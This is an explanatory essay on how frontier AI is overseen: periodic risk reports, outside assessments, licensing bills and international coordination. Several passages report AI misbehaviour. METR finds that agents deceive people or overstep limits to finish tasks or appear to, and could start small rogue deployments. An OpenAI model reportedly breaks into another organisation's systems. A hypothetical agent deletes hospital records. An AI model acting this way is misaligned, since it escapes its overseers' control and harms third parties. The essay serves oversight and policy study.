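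The first report came out in February 2026 and the second on 14 August, with a coverage date of 15 July. The third is due by mid-February 2027 under the policy. In the 186-page August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a serious lapse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters meant to stop a model from helping to build a biological weapon did not run on the contractor chats from May 2025 to April 2026. No product launch would have required Anthropic to disclose this. thezvi, who had been sceptical of periodic reports, concluded that the company had revealed a lot of new information it "did not have to disclose".

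However, Anthropic decides which internal models are significantly riskier, and the 30 days begin only when it makes that decision. Staff may have been using the model for some time by then. Outsiders can also disagree with such judgements. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It appeared on 5 November, almost four months after the coverage date.

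The policy requires an outside review only when Anthropic heavily redacts a report on models that have crossed its threshold for automating AI research, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, requests a review. The policy is voluntary, so Anthropic can change the schedule.

### METR's assessment of four companies

When companies run their own testing schedule, they choose the evidence. In early 2026 METR tried an outside assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. It covered the same period for each company, 16 February to 16 March, whether or not the company was about to release anything. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published on 19 May, gives the results.

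Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought, the unedited text in which a model reasons before it answers. Each also shared non-public information about the models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored AI internally, and the pace of progress. METR combined this with its own tests, published research and records of past misbehaviour.

METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence by means, motive and opportunity. On means, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, when progress was easy to check, but were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. On motive, METR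 found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios where an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

METR's main conclusion was that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active company investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible "in the coming months". A finding like this goes out of date quickly, which is a reason to repeat the exercise.

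The rules on publication were a compromise. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. No company had the right to approve the public report, but each saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. Companies could remove or anonymise details about themselves, and METR noted these changes only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. A company could also have withdrawn without public notice before it approved the use of its information.

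METR acknowledges the drawbacks of this approach. It avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the result. It depends on good relations with the companies for access, although METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says METR accepts no payment for the work beyond access and free use of models. METR stands by its conclusions but says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. Readers can learn from the report roughly how dangerous internal agents were in early 2026, but not which of the four companies was the most careful.

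METR planned to run a similar exercise in late 2026. It now lists a second round of risk assessment, from August to October, but by 5 December its home page featured no second report covering several companies. It had published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers only one company and how much AI is speeding up its research. The disclosure terms were stricter this time, because METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR used that right to report that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other developers move faster.

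### Costs, secrets and stale results

Regular assessment is labour-intensive. The METR pilot took substantial work from staff at all four companies, and few people can do such work well. A company that releases models often might still save effort by replacing a full report at every launch with one each quarter. Anthropic's policy also lets it analyse similar models together. The work is harder to justify for a smaller developer whose models are well behind the frontier, so supporters suggest exempting models below a minimum capability.

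Testing on a regular schedule also gives regulators somewhat less leverage than requiring a test before release. A company that must test a model before release can't sell it until the test is done, but a company whose quarterly report is late can keep using and selling its models unless a regulator steps in. To give scheduled testing the same force, a legislature would need to add fines or a power to suspend use.

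Companies understandably fear leaks, since competitors can learn from a report on an unreleased model what is coming and perhaps how the company built it. Delays and redactions reduce the problem, but readers who can't see the evidence must take the conclusions on trust. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Rival companies could then copy safety methods that work, independent scientists could form their own views, and everyone could judge whether the evaluators were any good. Cotra, who works at METR but gives only her own views in the essay, accepts that full openness is impossible because trade secrets need protection. She also thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" safety, because the companies' claims are still too vague to prove or disprove.

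The most difficult objection to scheduled testing is that developers in effect use an old model's results to vouch for new models that arrive between tests. Supporters reply that a company's safeguards should be strong enough for any model it has a reasonable chance of training within the next several months, ideally six, and not only for the one it has just tested. If capabilities grow steadily, the safeguards will then still be adequate for a new model.

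Under Anthropic's own schedule, the margin would have to last about seven months. The August report describes the situation on 15 July, and the next one may appear as late as mid-February. A six-month margin would run out about a month before then, unless one of the extra triggers produced an update. thezvi thought even the 30 days between coverage and publication had become "quite a while".

Measuring a safety buffer is also difficult. Anthropic's early policy included a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that buffer. It could not confidently predict capabilities that far ahead, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal as long as capabilities improved smoothly.

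If progress doubled in speed, a margin meant to last six months would last three. Supporters of regular testing accept that reports would then have to come more often, but good reports take time to produce. Anthropic gave up testing every three months in 2024 because it led to rushed work, and METR took nine weeks after its assessment window closed to publish its report. If progress were fast enough, a full assessment would be out of date by the time it was published, and developers would have to rely on quick automated tests between reports or slow down until the assessment was finished.

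## The case for government approval before release

Under an approval rule, a company could not start selling a model until a public authority had examined it and agreed to its release. A testing calendar is weaker because a company that misses a date can keep selling its model. Supporters want an approval rule for the most capable models, which might help someone kill many people or might escape their developer's control.

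The main argument for requiring approval before release is that a report filed after a catastrophe cannot undo it. If a model has helped someone spread a dangerous pathogen, a prompt incident report may protect people from the next model, but it comes too late for anyone already infected. Some releases are also irreversible. Khawam points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that a developer who publishes a model's weights for anyone to download loses control of the model from then on. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, so the argument is strongest for open-weight models.

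Whether requiring approval is worthwhile depends on how much the delay costs and how much harm the examination prevents. Suppose a month's delay costs a developer and its customers $500 million, and the accident people fear would cost $100 billion. The examination's benefit exceeds its cost if it lowers the chance of that accident by more than half a percentage point. A model well behind the frontier is unlikely to carry that much extra risk. If the examiners' tests can't detect the danger, the delay has no benefit, however large the possible loss.

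Government approval before release was a respectable idea in the AI industry before it became controversial. OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed requiring federal approval for advanced systems. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a Department of Energy programme whose safety criteria these systems would have had to meet before being sold. The department would have had 90 days to set up the programme, and developers who ignored it would have faced fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial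 Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

Support widened after a series of incidents with AI agents in the summer of 2026. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and others in a letter to Senate leaders. The groups asked for binding government safety standards and more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally".

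### How approval would work

Suppose a developer finishes a model in February and applies on 1 March to release it. The developer gives the examiners its own test results, a description of its safeguards and access to the model. The examiners also need a version without the safeguards, to find out what a user could do after getting round them.

The examiners, who may be government staff or private evaluators, then have a fixed period, say 30 days, to run their own tests. Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress in October 2026 that would let the companies pay private evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that with only about five frontier companies to examine, a government team could be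 faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch.

The authority has to decide by 31 March whether to approve the model, refuse it, or approve it on conditions, such as releasing it only to vetted customers or adding stronger filters on biology questions. A statute has to specify what justifies a refusal, and Anthropic's draft sets a high threshold. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to tell the Commerce Department.

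A statute also has to specify what happens if the examiners are late. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, published in June 2026, includes a mandatory examination by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department. But CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead. Khan concludes that the force of this requirement would depend on whether CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. Under a strict licence, the model would have to wait, so understaffing would hurt developers instead of the public and give companies a reason to lobby for a bigger CAISI budget.

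If the agency refuses to approve a model, the developer needs a way to appeal, first within the agency and then in court. American courts are wary of "prior restraint", a rule that makes people get official permission before they publish something. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing scheme should include free-speech protections anyway. Clear criteria, short deadlines and fast court review would provide some of this protection. Speed also matters commercially, because a model would be outdated by the end of a year-long appeal.

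### Approval without a statute

The United States acquired something close to an approval system on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, without any new law from Congress. Under the order's key section, as Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, national security agencies would build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and then design a framework for developers. A developer could ask whether its unreleased model qualified as a frontier model, and give the government access for up to 30 days before release. The limit was 90 days in a leaked earlier draft.

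The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Just Security argues that the president had little choice, since courts would quickly stop a permit system without a statute authorizing it. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order nevertheless lays the foundation for a mandatory system, because a government benchmark could show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

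Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Claude Fable 5. The department barred foreigners from using Fable 5, and Anthropic had to withdraw both models. They returned on 1 July, after 19 days. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the order apparently came after Amazon reported a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. There had been no formal test or agreed threshold. Transformer, a publication sympathetic to AI safety rules, called the result "the worst version" of a licensing regime, partly because nobody could tell whether the government was worried about safety or punishing a company it disliked.

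The legal basis was also doubtful. Export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even within the United States. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, this fits chatbots poorly because their answers do not exist until someone asks a question. The department might instead have listed the models' weights as controlled goods, but in May 2025 the administration had rescinded the rule that would have created that category.

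Next, on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of trusted organisations vetted by the government, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). In a formal system this would be an approval with conditions, but here outsiders could not see which finding had led to the conditions or what would lift them.

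The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". The nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued to obtain it (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). In October, Conner still could not establish which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether participating developers may share their models with foreign governments (*The Many Open Questions*, in the legal publication Lawfare, 2026). The last point could matter a great deal for joint testing with allies.

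PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some companies that had welcomed the administration's hands-off approach began to miss the more predictable regulation of the Biden years. The demands have kept growing, and the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

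### The bills before Congress

Congress could replace this improvised system with a statute, and four bills would give federal officials power to stop a dangerous model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. The fourth, the AI Kill Switch Act from Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican), covers systems that are already running.

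| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Evaluation by independent organisations | Approval before release, after evaluation by independent organisations | Testing by government evaluators inside the companies | Developers must be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems |
| Who can stop a model | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary | Department of Homeland Security |
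| On what test | Danger, with no binding federal safety standards | Whether the model earns approval | Standards set by the government | Certain emergencies |
| Stage | Evaluation, with no general licence | Before public release | Before internal or public deployment | After deployment |

The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, is the clearest licensing bill. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, with the important difference that Congress would have voted for it. In his September essay *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas, and wanted a law requiring every company to have them.

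The FRONTIER Act requires less. The version introduced in July used the same computing threshold and the same figures for catastrophic risk as California's law. It assigned the heaviest duties based on how much a company and its affiliates had spent developing AI over the previous 36 months, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), whereas California uses revenue. A new company that had raised billions of dollars but had no sales could therefore escape California's rules for large developers but not the bill's upper tiers.

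The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would let CAISI require companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to maintain a set level of human oversight, so CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would give them a reason to be careful even with a model that has passed every test.

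The bill's sponsors are two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from Jacobs' office, Maloy argues that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of the other measures would take effect 18 months later. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, regular testing would begin in July 2028.

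Lieu and Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act on 23 July, after an OpenAI model had broken into another organisation's systems on its own. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies. This power is useful for a model on a company's own servers, and using it doesn't require predicting what the model will do. It works badly for an open-weight model, because the developer can't reach the copies that other people have downloaded. Like an incident report, a shutdown order also depends on somebody noticing the emergency first.

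None of the four bills is law. Stanciuc reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026) that senators in September expected no progress on three other Senate AI bills, including a separate kill switch bill from Senator John Kennedy.

### The EU's power to step in

The EU has chosen something between reporting and approval. A developer does not need the European Commission's permission to release a general-purpose model, but since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate a model, even before release, restrict access to it and fine the company, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026). These powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission can fine a company just for refusing to supply information.

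The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the supervisors had been very cooperative until August. The requests showed that the office now expected companies to have their documents ready. Providers of models with systemic risk, the most capable group under the AI Act, also had to answer questions about their special duties.

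The EU's approach differs from licensing mainly in who has to act first. A model can go on sale unless the Commission notices a problem in time, whereas a licence would keep it off the market until the authority agreed. To help the Commission notice problems, the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build products on other firms' models. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. This approach avoids holding up dozens of harmless models to catch one dangerous one. But if the dangerous model is open-weight, an order issued a week after release will not get the weights back.

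### Vague terms, secret criteria and private models

Critics of approval point out that regulators would have to apply terms that nobody has defined. Khan finds that OpenAI's blueprint doesn't define "severe risk", although the rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on it. There is also no accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement. Khan sees a similar problem with a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, there was still no settled definition of the incidents that companies must report.

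Supporters can reply that the states have already defined catastrophic risk, and that Anthropic's draft and the July FRONTIER Act both follow that definition closely. This answers part of the objection, but the definition describes an outcome, such as 50 deaths, and an examiner has only test scores. Someone still has to decide which score on a biology test means that a model could help kill 50 people, and the definition doesn't settle whether regulators can do that reliably. A legislature can at least require the authority to publish its thresholds and explain each refusal.

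The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, raised a second objection in May, warning that a regulatory choke point "will inevitably become a tool of political power" for a later administration. The institute prefers voluntary testing. Anthropic and OpenAI have given CAISI early access to models since 2024, and several other companies agreed to do so in May 2026. Companies could share any model with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release, and the government could respond to threats using powers it already has.

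The events of June support the institute's fear but weaken the case for its remedy. The government had no licensing law, yet it used an old power designed for something else to force a company to withdraw its models. Officials can therefore block models without a statute, and its absence mainly leaves developers without published criteria, a deadline or a clear route of appeal. Under the test in Anthropic's draft, the government would have had to show an imminent risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, and a report of a jailbreak would probably not have been enough. Still, a statute would make blocking a model a normal government function, and a hostile administration might use a clear legal power more often than a doubtful one.

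Some secrecy is reasonable. If the agencies published every question in their cyber benchmark, developers could train models to do well or badly on it, and attackers might learn from it. But the government could keep the questions classified and still publish which models it reviews, how long a review takes and what score leads to a restriction.

The third objection is that approval before release, like any rule tied to launch, would not cover a model that stays internal, such as Anthropic's Model 2. The SAFE AI Act draft addresses this by requiring tests before internal deployment. That again raises the problem of deciding when internal use begins, but evaluators already working inside the company could see the model in use and would not have to rely on an official start date. Companies will worry about how much else the evaluators see, and evaluators who spend years in the same office may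 come to share the company's outlook.

Approval is hardest to apply to open-weight models, where the argument for it is strongest. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that recent rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating these models. Even a licensing law that survived in court would not bind a foreign developer, who could publish a similar model for Americans to download.

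## The case for international coordination

People who put international coordination first think that no national rule, including a licensing law, can bind developers abroad. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, give three reasons for coordination. The harm an AI system causes can cross borders. States that compete without an agreement may neglect safety to keep up with one another. A government that wants to check who is training large models also needs help from abroad, because the supply chain for AI hardware is global.

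Just Security cites as evidence the recent failure of the global response to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Thousands of people used Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children. This should have been an easy case, because no country protects child sexual abuse material as free speech. California's attorney general invoked state law, but was only "one voice among many".

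The premise is stronger for some risks than for others. An EU order can restrict a foreign company's chatbot in Europe, but it can't recall downloaded copies of a model or stop a pathogen that somebody abroad made with the help of AI.

Supporters of international coordination disagree about what governments should agree on first. Some would start with common technical standards for tests, incident reports and audits. Others want a binding agreement that can stop a model.

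### Making test results comparable

Suppose two countries test the same model on the same hacking tasks, and both treat a score above 50% as dangerous. The model has a 20% chance of solving each task in one attempt. The first country allows one attempt per task and reports a score of about 20%. The second allows ten and counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, it reports a score of about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Both countries tested correctly, but the first would approve the model and the second would restrict it.

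Government AI institutes have been working on this problem together since November 2024. Their network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China is not a member. The group began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It published its first guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026.

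The guidance separates how a model produces its answers from how testers grade them. Grading should always use the same criteria and the same graders. Prompts and settings are harder to standardise, because a prompt that suits one model may not show what another can do. Testers who want to know how dangerous a model could become should look for its best performance, even if that means prompting each model differently. They should then record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the score. A standard for testing dangerous capabilities would therefore have to require comparable effort for each model, which is harder to check than whether the prompts were identical.

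The network has also run three joint tests. The second covered how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). *International joint testing exercise*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes the third and largest test, which covered agents. Its list of participants includes every member except the United States. The participants were more interested in how to test agents than in ranking the models, which they kept anonymous.

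One part of the exercise tested whether agents would leak sensitive information or assist with fraud, using about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. The better of the two models behaved safely in at most 57% of cases in any language, compared with a best result of about 99% in an earlier exercise based on conversation. The two exercises used different models and topics, so the gap is only rough evidence that agents are harder to make safe. The participants also had two AI models grade the agents. These disagreed with human graders in about 23% and 28% of cases, and in most languages they were more lenient. A country that relied on AI graders would therefore tend to report safer agents than one that used human graders.

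In the cybersecurity part, the testers started with identical settings and then changed them one at a time. The results and the guidance show how much a standard has to specify.

| What a standard must fix | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The ability under test | Two "cyber" tests may measure different skills |
| The tasks | A model that has trained on published questions may score higher than it would on new ones |
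| Randomness of the model's output | One model's accuracy fell as randomness rose, while the other's barely changed |
| Length limit for each attempt | A low limit can hide an ability, although doubling it made almost no difference here |
| The test environment | Software faults affected 13–40% of the tasks the agents failed, and may have lowered their scores |
| The graders | AI graders were often more lenient than people |

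Some of these details are dangerous to share. A foreign institute can't repeat a biology test without seeing the questions, but the questions may help somebody build a weapon. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a proposal from Canada's institute to be as open as possible about aims and methods but withhold dangerous datasets and ways of getting round safeguards.

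The guidance doesn't yet cover the tests that matter most for frontier AI: tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person, and tests of how a model tends to behave. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so two institutes could agree that a model scored 60% and still disagree about whether to worry. The members plan to work on agents next. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that in February 2026, the members and other experts had not agreed on how flexible a template for test reports should be.

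National interests also limit what the network can do. The American institute, CAISI (2026), said it would keep promoting rigorous measurement in the network and "continue to advocate for U.S. interests".

### Common incident reports and outside audits

Incident reports are hard to combine if every country asks different questions. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out the OECD's common framework for these reports in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. They collected 88 possible items from four sources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its portal for product recalls, its monitor of AI incidents in the news, and a separate public database of AI incidents. They kept an item if at least three sources used it or if it added an essential detail. This left 29 items, of which seven are mandatory.

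The common reporting format leaves each country free to decide which events companies must report and how officials respond. It makes reports easier to compare but doesn't require anyone to file one. Perset and colleagues urged countries to agree on a format before building their own reporting systems, because changing those systems later would be costly. Since then, California, New York and Illinois have adopted reporting triggers much narrower than the OECD's definition of an incident, so many events that fit the common format will never reach an official in those states.

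Companies have made a smaller arrangement of their own. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, such as ways round their safeguards; threats, such as groups trying to steal or manipulate a model; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A company may use what it receives only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving its tests. The Forum says the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies, but its brief gives no examples. The pilot covered Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. No Chinese developer took part, and governments are not parties, although the Forum is exploring how to share information with them.

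A foreign government also needs to know whether a company does what it says. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors use confidential information to check developers' safety and security claims, and judge developers' practices against outside standards. This goes further than the Illinois audits, which check whether a developer has followed its own framework. The independent auditors would examine the whole company, including its internal use of AI, its computer security and how its managers make safety decisions.

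Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The first is the best of current practice, which they recommend as a starting point for all frontier AI. They want the most advanced companies to reach the second soon. At that level, auditors get more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. A rival government would probably want that level, since it has the least reason to take the company's word.

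The audits would combine regular in-depth reviews, extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident, and automatic monitoring of details that change quickly. Auditors would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions no longer held. Brundage and colleagues also want a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the American board that oversees auditors of listed companies. The new body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. For such an audit to count abroad, other governments would have to accept the auditor's accreditation.

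Some of the proposal's more than 40 contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which test AI or other products and could gain work from it, so its warning about poor audits is worth taking seriously. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) reports that leading AI companies have already committed to letting outside evaluators into their operations, but as the title suggests, access does not guarantee useful results.

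### A treaty that pauses dangerous models

A developer can go through all of these procedures, receive a bad result and release its model anyway, unless a national law prevents it. Supporters of a binding agreement want governments to promise one another that they will stop such releases. Scholefield and colleagues, two of whom work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, propose a conditional AI safety treaty, under which development could continue unless auditors found an unacceptable risk.

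The treaty would apply to models trained with computing power above a set threshold, ideally including military models as well as civilian ones. Scholefield and colleagues would leave the figure to the AI institutes, which could add other measures and would revise the threshold as algorithms improve. The earlier proposals they review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, all below California's 10²⁶. The lowest would cover many models far behind the frontier.

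A model above the threshold would need audits by AI institutes or other public bodies during its development, at intervals the institutes approve. The auditors would have at least some access to the model's inner workings. They could also demand a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks stay below a stated level. The institutes "should be convinced" that the model poses no unacceptable risk from misuse, malfunction or loss of control.

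If the institutes determine that a model poses such a risk, its government must ensure that development pauses. The provisions don't specify whether development must pause when a test fails to convince the institutes that a model is safe but doesn't show that it is dangerous. They also don't specify what a developer has to do to resume work, or what happens if two institutes disagree.

The gap matters because researchers disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues summarise, assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, and therefore wants tests that would persuade almost anyone, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could create a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would make developers show that their models are safe, as companies in other high-risk industries must. They accept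 that developers can't yet explain how a model reaches its conclusions, so regulators might have to settle for broader assessments of risk.

Under other clauses, accredited private auditors would check a developer's security, risk management and safety culture, meaning whether staff and managers actually prioritize safety. For comparison, international inspectors study safety culture at nuclear plants by reading documents and interviewing employees. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computing power they use. Governments would verify compliance by monitoring the supply of chips and inspecting facilities. The treaty would make no exception for an international research laboratory, whereas several other proposals would let one build models too dangerous for private companies.

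Scholefield and colleagues say the treaty needs both the United States and China to be effective. They would also let AI institutes trigger a pause, which would be a large change for the existing network. In early 2025 China had no official national institute, though researchers had identified five Chinese institutions that together did similar work. The network's guidance covers how to measure, and no member has agreed to let the others stop a domestic company.

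### A general halt, or agreed warning signs

Some people think that waiting for a model to fail an audit is too dangerous. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, has drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds human ability in most fields. The draft says humanity could probably survive even unprecedented catastrophes caused by the misuse of AI. Its greater concern is AI systems that become capable of permanently taking control from humans, which it says would plausibly lead to extinction.

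The draft agreement would limit the scale of AI training and ban some kinds of research until developers could build superintelligence safely. According to MIRI, the agreement's first article forbids countries to develop superintelligence or allow anyone in their territory to work towards it. Members would not have to enforce the ban against countries outside the agreement, but they would have to help with, or at least not obstruct, reasonable enforcement measures, including sanctions and restrictions on assets. The agreement would also recognise a right to carry out narrow cyber or military operations against facilities developing superintelligence if other methods failed.

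A halt would avoid some of the difficulty of deciding which finished model is safe enough. Scholefield and colleagues themselves quote the UK institute as saying that tests can't yet certify a system as safe, and a conditional treaty relies heavily on testers' judgement. But a halt would stop work that might have been harmless, and a mistaken accusation could lead to a military attack. In a version published in July 2026, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) say their draft would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now, but admit that the political will does not exist. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, thinks it could exist, because no country has an interest in building AI that might wipe out humanity.

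In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes a narrower form of coordination, in which the United States and China would agree in advance on signs that a dangerous AI ability is approaching too fast for safeguards to keep up. When those signs appear, both would slow or pause specified kinds of development before any model has the ability. The two countries would not have to share political values or agree on a speed limit for AI. Wagman once led the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets rules against money laundering.

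Wagman suggests signs such as AI doing more AI research on its own, increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities, and unusual growth in computing power. Checking cannot be perfect, so the aim is to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that compliance is the better choice.

Most of these signs are visible only from inside a company. METR assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which is close to the first sign on Wagman's list, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in the assessment. A government will find it hard to show a rival evidence that its own companies won't publish. Governments would also have to agree on numbers, because a phrase like "rapid growth" lets each side decide that the brake should not apply yet.

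### When an incident should go international

Countries also need a way to decide which incidents concern them all. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) propose eight criteria, applied in order, that lead to one of three results. Governments can escalate the incident, which means coordinating a response; send an alert, which means sharing information or offering help; or discard the incident because it needs no international response.

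Suppose an agent that manages appointments at a hospital in Portugal deletes the hospital's records after a software update. Staff restore them from a backup that evening. The hospital has to cancel several hundred appointments, but nobody is injured.

1. **Did AI help cause the incident?** Yes. The logs show that the agent gave the command.
2. **Is the incident outside the rules' scope?** No. It might have been if existing law excluded it, for example because the system was military.
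3. **Did AI help with a weapon of mass destruction, did someone copy the weights, or did the developer lose control?** No. The developer could still switch the agent off. A yes would mean escalating at once, even if nobody had been harmed.
4. **Is it part of a pattern?** Yes. Hospitals in Canada and Japan had the same failure after the same update, so officials assess the three cases together.
5. **What harm occurred, and how severe was it?** Officials put the combined disruption at Level 3 of 5, and escalation normally requires Level 4.
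6. **Does containing it require countries to work together?** No. The developer can withdraw the update everywhere on its own.
7. **Is there permanent damage with effects in other countries?** No. All three hospitals recovered their records.
8. **Was it a near miss that revealed a fault relevant elsewhere?** Yes. Only the backups prevented permanent loss, and other hospitals use the same agent.

The resulting alert lets hospitals in other countries check their backups before they install the update. If patients had died, raising the harm to Level 4, and hospitals had been running downloaded copies that the developer couldn't reach, governments would have escalated the incident. California's law would not have required the developer to report the original case, since it involved no injury or deception.

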